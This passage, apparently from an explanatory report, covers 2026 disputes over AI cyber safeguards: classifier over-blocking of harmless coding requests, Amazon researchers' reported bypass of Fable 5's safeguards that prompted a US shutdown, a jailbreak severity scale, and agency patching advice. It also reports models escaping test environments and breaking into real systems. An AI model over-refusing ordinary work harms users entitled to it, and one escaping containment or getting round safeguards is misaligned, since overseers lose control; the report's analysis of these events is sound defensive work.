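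*Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 'sets a new standard for coding'* (Kelly, 2026) reports the company's figure of 60% fewer cyber false positives, meaning harmless requests that the classifiers block. But interruptions remained a problem for programmers. Anthropic published scores for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 side by side, and paddo points out that Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Anthropic attributed the gap to the cyber safeguards. Since the two models have identical weights, this is one of the clearest measurements of how much the classifiers reduce performance in ordinary technical work.

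Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. Pogorelec reports that it produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing in Anthropic's chat app and its coding and office agents. Cyber blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. In the invented example, cutting wrong flags by 60% would leave about 20,000 honest sessions flagged alongside the same 99 malicious ones.

A classifier can block less because it stops fewer harmless requests by mistake or because it misses more attacks. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as those on Fable 5.1. If so, nearly all the blocks that disappeared were false positives, and the June settings were much stricter than they needed to be. Even so, Anthropic could not necessarily have launched Fable 5 safely with the looser settings, because it had five months less data then.

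Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and exploit generation, and blocked cyber requests still go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic has newer and more capable Opus models, but using one of those would give a blocked attacker better help. Blocked biology requests have gone to Opus 5 since July. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2, through an expanded Cyber Verification Program, to organisations that need the blocked cyber abilities.

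## June and July 2026: one reported bypass takes a model offline

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. A report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards, appears to have prompted the ban. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

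### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and a launch partner in Project Glasswing. Its researchers got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon promptly told Anthropic.

Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, describe how the finding then reached the government. On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies.

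The next day officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the bypass or withdraw the models. A source familiar with the company said the demand was the first sign that the government considered Fable 5 a security threat. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, but does not say when officials made those requests.

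A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which arrived at 5:21 pm in Washington, required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Under US export rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export", so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Both models were offline by 10 pm, while Anthropic's other models stayed available.

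### What worried the government

Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary, but he cited a rule about technology that might reach military intelligence services. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) describes the same worry about China and Russia.

Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber abilities, according to Herrera and Nolan. They also summarise a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations as Mythos customers, many of them overseas, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected that one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, had Chinese connections. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. SK Telecom, which some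 outlets named as the firm, denied any link with China. The National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) adds that officials were concerned about unauthorised Chinese access.

These concerns help explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Anthropic had already lifted that model's cyber safeguards for its vetted partners, so a bypass gave them nothing new. Withdrawing Mythos 5 makes more sense if officials were also worried about who had access to it, although they may have treated two versions of one model as a single product.

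The government also had a dispute with Anthropic from earlier in the year. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the administration had labelled it a supply chain risk.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order before a House committee. S&P Global (2026) reports that he denied acting on a phone call and said the government had evaluated the risks of the model's spread. When asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the original safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts are second-hand, but they could both be true if CAISI thought the underlying model was dangerous and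 its safeguards were good.

### Anthropic's comparison with weaker models

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the evening of the shutdown, describes the flaws shown in the demonstration as minor and previously known. The company said other public models could find them without any bypass, and argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new model.

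By 30 June Anthropic had compared Fable 5 with other models on the examples in Amazon's report. Less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

This is good evidence that the researchers' results gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence about what else the bypass might have unlocked. A bypass that works on easy flaws may or may not work on the ones that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic says the bypass exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its published comparison covers only the examples in the report. Part of the dispute may have arisen because officials were worried about what the bypass could lead to, while Anthropic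 pointed to what it had produced.

Anthropic's first statement also left out the exploit demonstration. The company later described everything in the report as routine defensive work that Fable 5 blocked only as a precaution. But its own list of categories classifies exploit development as high-risk dual use, which it wanted Fable 5 to refuse for all users. On that reading, the safeguards did fail to block something they were meant to block, though the failure was harmless.

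Katie Moussouris, an outsider, had read the research paper before the order, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. She created Microsoft's bug bounty programme and now runs Luta Security. She signed an open letter against the restrictions. Her view deserves some weight because she knew the technical details, though Anthropic had asked her for an assessment.

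### The security leaders' letter

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised the letter, which went to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, on 14 June. Cybersecurity Dive counted 76 signatures the next morning. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150 signatories by 16 June, including security chiefs, researchers and executives at companies such as Adobe, Zoom and Sophos.

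They argued that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", since many signatories used other models for the same work every day. They also complained that the order had taken the best models away from defenders while Chinese developers were only months behind.

The two complaints are in tension, because if other models are about as good, defenders lost little in those weeks. Anthropic's own test results support the signatories' comparison for finding flaws but not for exploiting them, where Mythos 5 was far ahead of Opus 4.8.

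The argument about precedent is stronger. A developer that could lose its best product over one report has good reason to block more defensive work than it otherwise would. Stamos went further, telling Axios that the government had in effect ruled out defensive security research on American models, but that overstates the effect.

For future policy, the signatories also asked for a democratic rule-making process with input from industry and academia, and for transparent enforcement that gives companies time to fix problems (Defense One, 2026), whereas Anthropic had been given an hour and a half.

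### Doubts about the legal authority

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs an export licence. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation about items at unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

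Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the order was new in several ways. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology, and it had never counted remote use of a model as an export. When a customer abroad uses Fable 5, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, and the customer only sends requests and receives answers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that remote access to software is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill that would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it had none.

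Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreigner in every country. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". He also raised free speech concerns, because American courts have treated published computer code as protected expression.

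Peter Swire, quoted by Scientific American, thought the government's real aim was to stop everyone, including Americans, from using the models. He compared the order to US limits on exporting encryption in the early 1990s, most of which the Clinton administration later loosened.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Its section on frontier models states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days later Anthropic needed a licence. This requirement was formally consistent with the order because Lutnick relied on older powers, but companies that had read the order would not have expected his letter.

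An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's statutory authority. Lutnick withdrew the controls soon afterwards, so the courts may never decide whether it did.

### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. Officials were reportedly insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which Anthropic had said at launch were probably impossible. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST (also part of the Commerce Department), published a proof in June that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

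The two sides settled for a more modest measure, a new classifier that Anthropic trained in work with the government and that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The model may still answer in a very small share of cases, but Anthropic says those answers lack enough detail to help an attacker. The figure does not measure how well the classifier handles new techniques. Resilient Cyber says CAISI verified the figure, but Anthropic reports only CAISI's general judgement that the old and new safeguards were both extraordinarily strong.

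The fix made the model worse for honest users, because the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the extra blocks kept very little from attackers, who could get the same help elsewhere. The main benefit of the blocks was probably getting the model back online.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Bove puts the number of partners at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The less restricted model thus returned first to a vetted group, while the public version with all its safeguards stayed offline. OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

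Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for many of its Glasswing partners. Some European lawmakers described Washington's power over the models as a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to have its own.

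### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic and the government had disagreed about how serious the bypass was, and neither had an accepted way to measure it. In early July Anthropic published a draft severity scale it was developing with its Glasswing partners. The scale is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10.

The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale rates a jailbreak on four axes:

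| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | Speeds up even experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack the technique works on | One vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
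| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public |

A jailbreak has a high capability gain if its output would help a security expert, and it is easy to weaponise if the user needs little experience with language models. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain because an attacker still needs security expertise to sort good results from bad.

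The assessor adds up the four scores and converts the total to a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example of the highest and lowest levels: a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, and a jailbreak that yields a textbook attack from common tutorials rates CJS-0.

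If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum rating, which assessors may raise but not lower. They might raise it if one output is dangerous enough by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, if nobody can fix the problem soon, or if the jailbreak becomes much more dangerous when combined with others that are still open.

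Anthropic has not attached a full set of deadlines to the scale. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, it promises to begin deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It also opened a programme for researchers to report jailbreaks, and planned to have staff monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

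### The same output in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in very widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and used it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large, because the attacker would have had a way into many systems that nobody yet knew to protect.

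Suppose somebody jailbreaks a model today and gets the same output. The scale measures what a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, and every scanner already detects Log4Shell. The gain is therefore zero, scoring stops, and the jailbreak is CJS-0, even though an attacker can still do serious damage to a company that never installed the patch.

By the same reasoning, Amazon's bypass would probably rate CJS-0 if the examples in the report were all it could produce. Every model Anthropic tested could match the exploit demonstration, so an assessor would stop before considering how easy the technique was to use. If further tests had shown that the bypass also worked on flaws only Mythos could find, the rating would have been much higher.

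### Who does the scoring

A developer has a strong interest in the outcome of the scale's most important judgement, which is how much capability a jailbreak adds. If a company decides that a jailbreak of its own model adds none, the assessment ends there. The ban on lowering scores gives little protection, because it applies only after somebody has set the initial score. The draft doesn't name an independent party with the power to raise a score.

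*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, by Gleave and his co-authors, says that in practice developers listen but contest how severe a finding is, decide alone how long a fix will take, and don't guarantee to act at all. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of the leading developers before release. A common scale would at least oblige a developer to say which axis it disputes, and outsiders could check some answers. For instance, anybody with access to Haiku 4.5 and the details of the Amazon report could repeat Anthropic's comparison. But few people have those details, and publishing them would raise the jailbreak's discoverability.

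Resilient Cyber proposes moving the scale to an independent body, preferably OWASP. OWASP is a software security organisation that is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project, but the argument holds regardless of his role. Software makers that score their own flaws face the same doubts about credibility.

His other complaint is that the scale ignores where a model is running. The same jailbreak matters far more on an agent that controls a company's live systems than on a customer service chatbot. This is a serious omission for businesses worried about someone hijacking their agents, but it matters less for the misuse that Anthropic's classifiers address, where the attacker chooses the target and supplies the tools.

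### Moving baselines and small gains

Because other models keep improving, a jailbreak rated high one month may rate zero a few months later. Such a rating is reasonable for deciding which bypass to fix first, but it is a poor guide to total danger because it falls when more attackers can do the damage.

The baseline could also become circular if developers counted a rival's jailbroken model as an existing tool, because each could then excuse its own weakness by pointing to the others'. Anthropic avoided this in June, since it said the other models found the flaws without a bypass. The draft's phrase "comparable publicly deployed resources" leaves some room for argument over whether jailbroken models count.

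Small gains can also add up. Suppose an attack has five steps and existing tools give an attacker a 60% chance of completing each one, so the whole attack succeeds about 8% of the time. A jailbreak that raises the odds on one step to 75% raises the overall chance to only about 10%, an increase an assessor might well dismiss. Five such jailbreaks, one for each step, raise it to about 24%, three times the original chance.

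The scale handles this well when a single technique helps with all five steps, because that technique scores high on breadth. If each step uses a different technique, an assessor has to notice that they fit together and use the discretion to raise the level. That is unlikely if an attacker spreads the steps across several companies' models and no company sees all the reports. Anthropic also doesn't make clear whether an assessor can still raise a jailbreak's level after scoring has stopped at zero.

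### What became of the scale

The draft preceded, and may have led to, a wider industry proposal. In November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, was proposing a CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks. It grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes. If developers adopt it, researchers will be able to compare jailbreaks across companies. But the forum is an association of the companies whose models would be scored.

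### Testing before release

The executive order of 2 June had set out a way for the government to examine strong models before release. Trump gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify. The agencies also had to design a voluntary arrangement under which developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and help choose those partners.

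The length of that period had been disputed. According to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. The period ends with the first release to trusted partners, so the public release could come much later.

When the controls ended, Anthropic committed to giving the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to assigning its own technical staff to help with the tests. Access to the safeguards goes beyond the order, whose classified test covers only what a model can do. The dispute in June was about whether safeguards would keep those abilities from the public, which a test of the model alone could not have settled.

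Anthropic also promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks, to submit new safeguards for independent testing and to share its threat reports before publication. It will set aside computing power for government research and take part in the vulnerability clearinghouse that the order created. It did not commit to a fixed number of days for testing before release.

More testing might not have prevented the June shutdown. Anthropic says the US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and Amazon's researchers still found a bypass within days after it. Testing would have helped mainly if Anthropic and the government had agreed beforehand which kinds of bypass would justify withdrawing a model.

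The arrangement is also less voluntary than the order suggests. At the July hearing, Ami Bera, a Democrat from California, asked what would make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit models whose developers did not follow the order's process. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a transparent law that applies equally to every developer.

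## From 2025 to November 2026: what national agencies advise organisations to do

In June 2026, while the US government was arguing with Anthropic about Fable 5's guardrails, US cybersecurity agencies and their allies were telling organisations how to prepare for attackers with similar models. Their advice is about protecting the systems under attack, so it should help whether or not the attacker's tool has guardrails.

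### A shorter forecast

In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thought it highly likely that skilled criminals would focus on getting around the safeguards on AI models and commercial penetration testing tools, and then sell the resulting tools as a service. The NCSC thought that only highly capable states would soon be able to use AI to its full potential in advanced operations.

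The NCSC said that attackers already needed only days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw and that AI would almost certainly shorten this further. It considered fully automated advanced attacks unlikely up to 2027 because advanced attacks would still require skilled people. That forecast seems less reliable after the Zero Energy results, though attackers in the best-documented real cases still made some decisions themselves.

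The advice became more urgent after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Two days later the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), which is responsible for Australia's cyber defence, published guidance with the announcement as its main example. Singapore issued an advisory on 15 April. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports that on 1 May the NCSC told organisations to expect a surge of urgent software updates as AI exposed old flaws.

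On 22 June the heads of six cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, published a joint statement to business leaders, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They expected the strongest models to transform both attack and defence, and wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months." They gave no evidence for this, but it was not a bold prediction by then, because Anthropic had already released a public Mythos-class model and withdrawn it.

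The agencies recommended five actions: reduce the attack surface, patch faster, deal with unsupported systems, tighten identity and access controls, and prepare for incidents. They admitted that none was new. The statement is three pages long and sets no deadlines, so the useful detail is in the guidance that individual agencies published before and after it.

### Taking systems off the internet

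An AI tool cannot attack a machine it cannot reach. If a company disconnects a server from the internet, an outsider with a working exploit for it must first find another way into the company's network. Disconnecting the server also works against zero-days, because the company doesn't need to know that a flaw exists.

*Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks*, published by the Australian Signals Directorate in July, gives the most demanding instruction. It tells large organisations to identify all their internet-facing services every day and remove any they don't need. A daily check is reasonable because staff in a large organisation often set up new services, and an attacker's software can look for new targets around the clock.

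People easily forget systems meant only for testing. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) tells organisations to find every development and test system that is open to the internet and immediately disconnect any to which they can't strictly control access. *Frontier AI* (2026), from New Zealand's NCSC, gives priority to administrators' login pages, old systems and operational technology (computers that control physical equipment such as pumps).

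Some systems, such as a bank's website, have to stay online. For these, the Australian guidance recommends network segmentation, which separates internet-facing services from each other and from the internal network. An intruder who takes over the website then needs further exploits or passwords to reach anything else. A capable AI agent may find them, but each extra step takes time and gives defenders another chance to notice the intrusion.

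### Patching within days

A patch stops an exploit from working on a patched machine, whether a person or an AI tool wrote the exploit, but it is difficult to install the patch before the exploit arrives. The Stack reports that in 2024 the British NCSC suggested installing routine updates within five days for internet-facing services and within a week for operating systems and applications. The agency has since updated its guidance.

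The NCSC advised organisations to handle the patch wave by starting with devices at the edge of the network and working inwards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*. It also recommended automatic hot patching, which installs a fix without a restart. The agency wants organisations to update by default except on safety-critical systems, according to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*. The exception is sensible because a faulty patch on a medical device, for example, could hurt someone.

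The United States has published more detailed deadlines. On 10 June, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, an order to federal agencies, partly because AI might shorten the time between a patch and the first attack. For each flaw, an agency has to answer four questions:

- Can anyone reach the affected machine from the internet?
- Is the flaw in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers have already used?
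- Can an attacker automate every step of the exploit?
- Does the exploit give total control of the machine, or only partial control?

If a flaw rates worst on all four counts, the agency has three days to fix it and must check whether somebody has already broken in, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Tenable, which sells vulnerability management software, says the 16 possible combinations of answers fall into five tiers. Other deadlines run up to 60 days, and the least urgent flaws can wait until the machine's next major upgrade.

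Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* notes that taking a machine off the internet can change its deadline, so an agency that cannot patch in time can do this to reduce the danger and gain time. Federal agencies must start meeting the deadlines within 180 days, by 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, set the same date for its suppliers to adopt matching rules.

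Even a three-day deadline cannot protect the first victims, because flaws enter the catalogue only after attackers have used them. A legal alert, *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, calls the deadline "extremely aggressive" and points out that it assumes a patch or another remedy already exists.

The Australian and American agencies disagree about minor flaws. Australia wants organisations to patch internet-facing services quickly, however minor the flaw, because attackers can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack and there may not be time to rate every new flaw. CISA tells agencies to put off low-risk fixes so they can make urgent ones faster.

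The low rate of exploitation, 0.23% in Google's figures, supports CISA's advice. But AI makes it easier to search for useful combinations, which strengthens the Australian argument. An organisation with reliable automatic updates can probably follow the Australian advice with little extra work. One that installs patches by hand would do better following CISA's order of priority.

### An invented example with 100 machines

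Suppose a company has 100 internet-facing machines with the same flaw. The vendor releases a fix on day 0, an exploit appears on day 2, and the company installs the fix on every machine on day 30. Each machine is at risk for 28 days, for a total of 2,800 machine-days.

| Machines left on the internet | Day of patching | Machine-days at risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 2,800 |
| 20 | 30 | 560 |
| 100 | 7 | 500 |
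| 20 | 7 | 100 |
| 20 | 3 | 20 |

Taking 80 machines off the internet reduces exposure about as much as patching all 100 by day 7, and doing both removes more than 96% of it. The company should still patch the 80 disconnected machines, since an intruder who gets into its network could reach them, but it has more time to do so.

The two measures differ more if the attacker has a zero-day. If the exploit appears ten days before the fix, 100 machines patched on day 7 are at risk for 1,700 machine-days, compared with 340 for 20 machines. Patching the 20 machines on day 3 instead would reduce the 340 only to 260, because they would still be at risk for the ten days before the fix existed.

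Machine-days measure how long machines are exposed, not how much damage attackers do. An attacker who can scan the whole internet in a few hours might break into all the exposed machines on day 2, and patching on day 7 would then protect none of them. The example also counts every machine equally, although one that holds the company's passwords may matter more than the other 99.

### Systems that no longer get patches

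In the example, the company eventually installs a fix. If the software's maker no longer supports the product, a fix may never come, and the machine-days keep adding up until the owner removes the machine. The Five Eyes agencies call such systems "strategic liabilities".

They also especially suit an attacker with an AI tool. A flaw in current software loses much of its value once the maker finds and patches it, while one in unsupported software can remain useful for years. A developer that uses Mythos to repair its current products does not help customers who still run a ten-year-old version, unless it fixes that version too.

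The Australian Signals Directorate wants boards to be less tolerant of unsupported services on the internet and to treat removing or replacing them as much more urgent. Until that happens, it says organisations should monitor these systems more closely and add other protections. An action sheet from New Zealand's NCSC tells owners to replace old systems or isolate them where operations allow.

Neither instruction includes a deadline for the replacement itself. This is a weakness, but an understandable one, because a hospital may have to replace an expensive scanner to get rid of the old computer inside it. Isolation is cheaper and can happen much sooner, although the hospital may lose functions that depend on the network, such as sending images to another department.

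### Passwords and permissions

An attacker with a valid password may not need an exploit, as in the February 2026 attack on FortiGate devices. Multi-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password, stops many of these attacks because an AI model cannot guess a code that only the user's phone or security key can produce.

Singapore's advisory is the most specific here. It asks for multi-factor authentication on every administrative interface, gateway and cloud management console. If a system cannot support multi-factor authentication, its owner should accept connections only from approved internet addresses. The advisory also tells organisations to revoke dormant accounts and remove access rights that people don't need for their jobs.

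Restricting access also helps after a break-in. If a website's account can read only the website's own files, an attacker who exploits the website doesn't immediately get the payroll records. For higher-risk environments, the British NCSC recommends privileged access workstations, which are separate computers that administrators use only for administration. If an administrator then opens a malicious email on an ordinary laptop, the sender doesn't get control of the whole network.

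These controls can have flaws of their own. The exploit that Google reported in May bypassed a second login step, though it still needed a valid password. This is a reason for organisations to use several controls, which the agencies call defence in depth, rather than rely on any one of them.

### What to do when somebody gets in

New Zealand's NCSC tells organisations to assume that attackers will compromise them. An organisation that is patched and well configured may still be vulnerable to a zero-day, but it can limit how far an intruder gets and how long recovery takes.

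CISA's implementation guidance describes an unusually fast response. Inside Privacy summarises the steps for a flaw that requires both a fix within three days and a check for intruders. The clock starts when CISA adds the flaw to its catalogue:

| Time elapsed | Main work |
|---|---|
| Up to 2 hours | Identify whether the flaw qualifies, call in the response team, and set up communications that don't rely on affected systems |
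| 2 to 24 hours | Save evidence that would disappear when a machine loses power, then install patches |
| 6 to 24 hours | Begin to contain affected systems |
| 24 to 48 hours | Look for signs of unauthorised access, movement to other machines and stolen data |
| 48 to 72 hours | Report what happened and recommend next steps |

The order of the work in the second row matters because installing a patch often involves a restart, which can erase traces of an intruder from the computer's memory. A patch also doesn't remove anyone who got in earlier, so a team that patches first may lose evidence of an intruder who is still inside.

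The Australian guidance advises organisations to keep recent, tested backups that an intruder cannot alter or delete. It also advises them to practise blocking network traffic quickly and resetting every user's password. A mass reset is disruptive, and an organisation that first tries one during an attack may lock out the people trying to stop the attack.

For faster attacks, the Australian agency recommends automated responses that managers have approved in advance, that affect only a small part of the system and that staff can reverse. Defenders would not have to wait for a manager's approval during an attack, which could help when attackers go from first access to bulk theft within hours, as in one of Anthropic's cases. Without the restrictions, an attacker could trigger false alarms to make defenders shut down their own services.

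### Using AI for defence

The Five Eyes agencies also told organisations to use AI to defend themselves, by finding flaws earlier, improving software and noticing unusual behaviour. The detailed guidance is more cautious. Australia's guidance suggests that organisations "consider" using AI to check their own code, read security logs and run penetration tests, with people supervising.

New Zealand's NCSC advises running an AI tool that looks for vulnerabilities in a sandbox, preferably in a test environment, with an account that has only the permissions it needs. It also warns that a hosted AI service may send a company's source code to the vendor. Britain's NCSC is most concerned with what organisations do after the search. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* reports that the agency advises against rushing into AI scanning, because organisations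 also need people and processes to deal with the results. Finding more flaws does little for a company that cannot install the patches it already has.

Australia's government has gone further and told its departments that they don't need the most advanced models to stay protected, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. This is reasonable for a department that mostly runs other people's software, since its main tasks are installing updates and controlling access. Organisations that write their own code have a stronger case for using a model like Mythos, because nobody else is likely to search that code for vulnerabilities. New Zealand's agency explained in *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026) that it is using frontier models to understand the risks.

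Fable 5.2's guardrails let a company check its own code but block penetration tests. A company that follows the Australian suggestion in full therefore needs either vetted access to a less restricted model or a product from a vendor that has such access.

In October, CISA, the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI standards centre also published voluntary guidance for the companies that build the models. The guidance followed a summer in which several developers reported models escaping from test environments and breaking into real organisations' systems, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026). The agencies recommend stronger isolation, outside auditors and rules for when to shut down a test. They warn developers not to rely only on other AI systems to monitor the model being tested.

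### How fast organisations patch now

The agencies' deadlines are much shorter than the time organisations usually take to fix flaws. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, down from 38% the year before, even though attackers were known to be using them. The median time for a full fix rose to 43 days, longer than the 30 days the invented company took. These are Verizon's figures, which CISA officials cite in a blog post about the directive, quoted by CyberScoop.

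The figures also predate Mythos Preview and the surge in disclosures during 2026. Organisations were falling behind before the strongest AI tools appeared, so guardrails on those tools could at best have kept the problem from getting worse.

CISA thinks its own deadlines are achievable because few flaws fall under the strictest one. At a large federal agency it analysed, 1% of vulnerabilities needed a fix within three days, while 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalogue and now works at the security company runZero, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent. He doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them today.

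The 1% figure comes from one agency, and CISA measured it before agencies had to meet the new deadlines. The share could rise if AI makes more exploits fully automatic, because automation is one of the four questions. Even at a constant 1%, urgent work would double if the number of disclosed flaws doubled, as it did between January and August.

There is some evidence that organisations can fix flaws faster. longform.social, citing the British government, reports on a central service that scans public bodies' internet-facing systems, tells them what to fix and follows up until they do. After the service was introduced, the time to fix flaws in the domain name system, the internet's address book, fell from 50 days to eight, and the time to fix other flaws fell from 53 days to 32. But 32 days is still too slow when an exploit arrives on day 2.

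### How fast attackers are

Guidance published in 2026 often measures the time attackers need in hours. The Australian agency says attackers can find vulnerabilities and develop exploits within hours, and New Zealand's action sheet says the time from discovery to exploitation is collapsing from days to hours. Singapore's advisory is more careful, saying that frontier models can "reportedly" cut the time needed to find a flaw and build an exploit from months to hours.

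These phrases describe different intervals. Building an exploit in a laboratory may take hours, but a criminal also needs to learn of the flaw, choose targets and have a reason to attack them. The first known attack on the BeyondTrust flaw came within four days of the advisory. Most disclosed flaws never lead to a known attack. The agencies' warning is more convincing as a description of what a well-prepared attacker can do than of how long attackers usually take.

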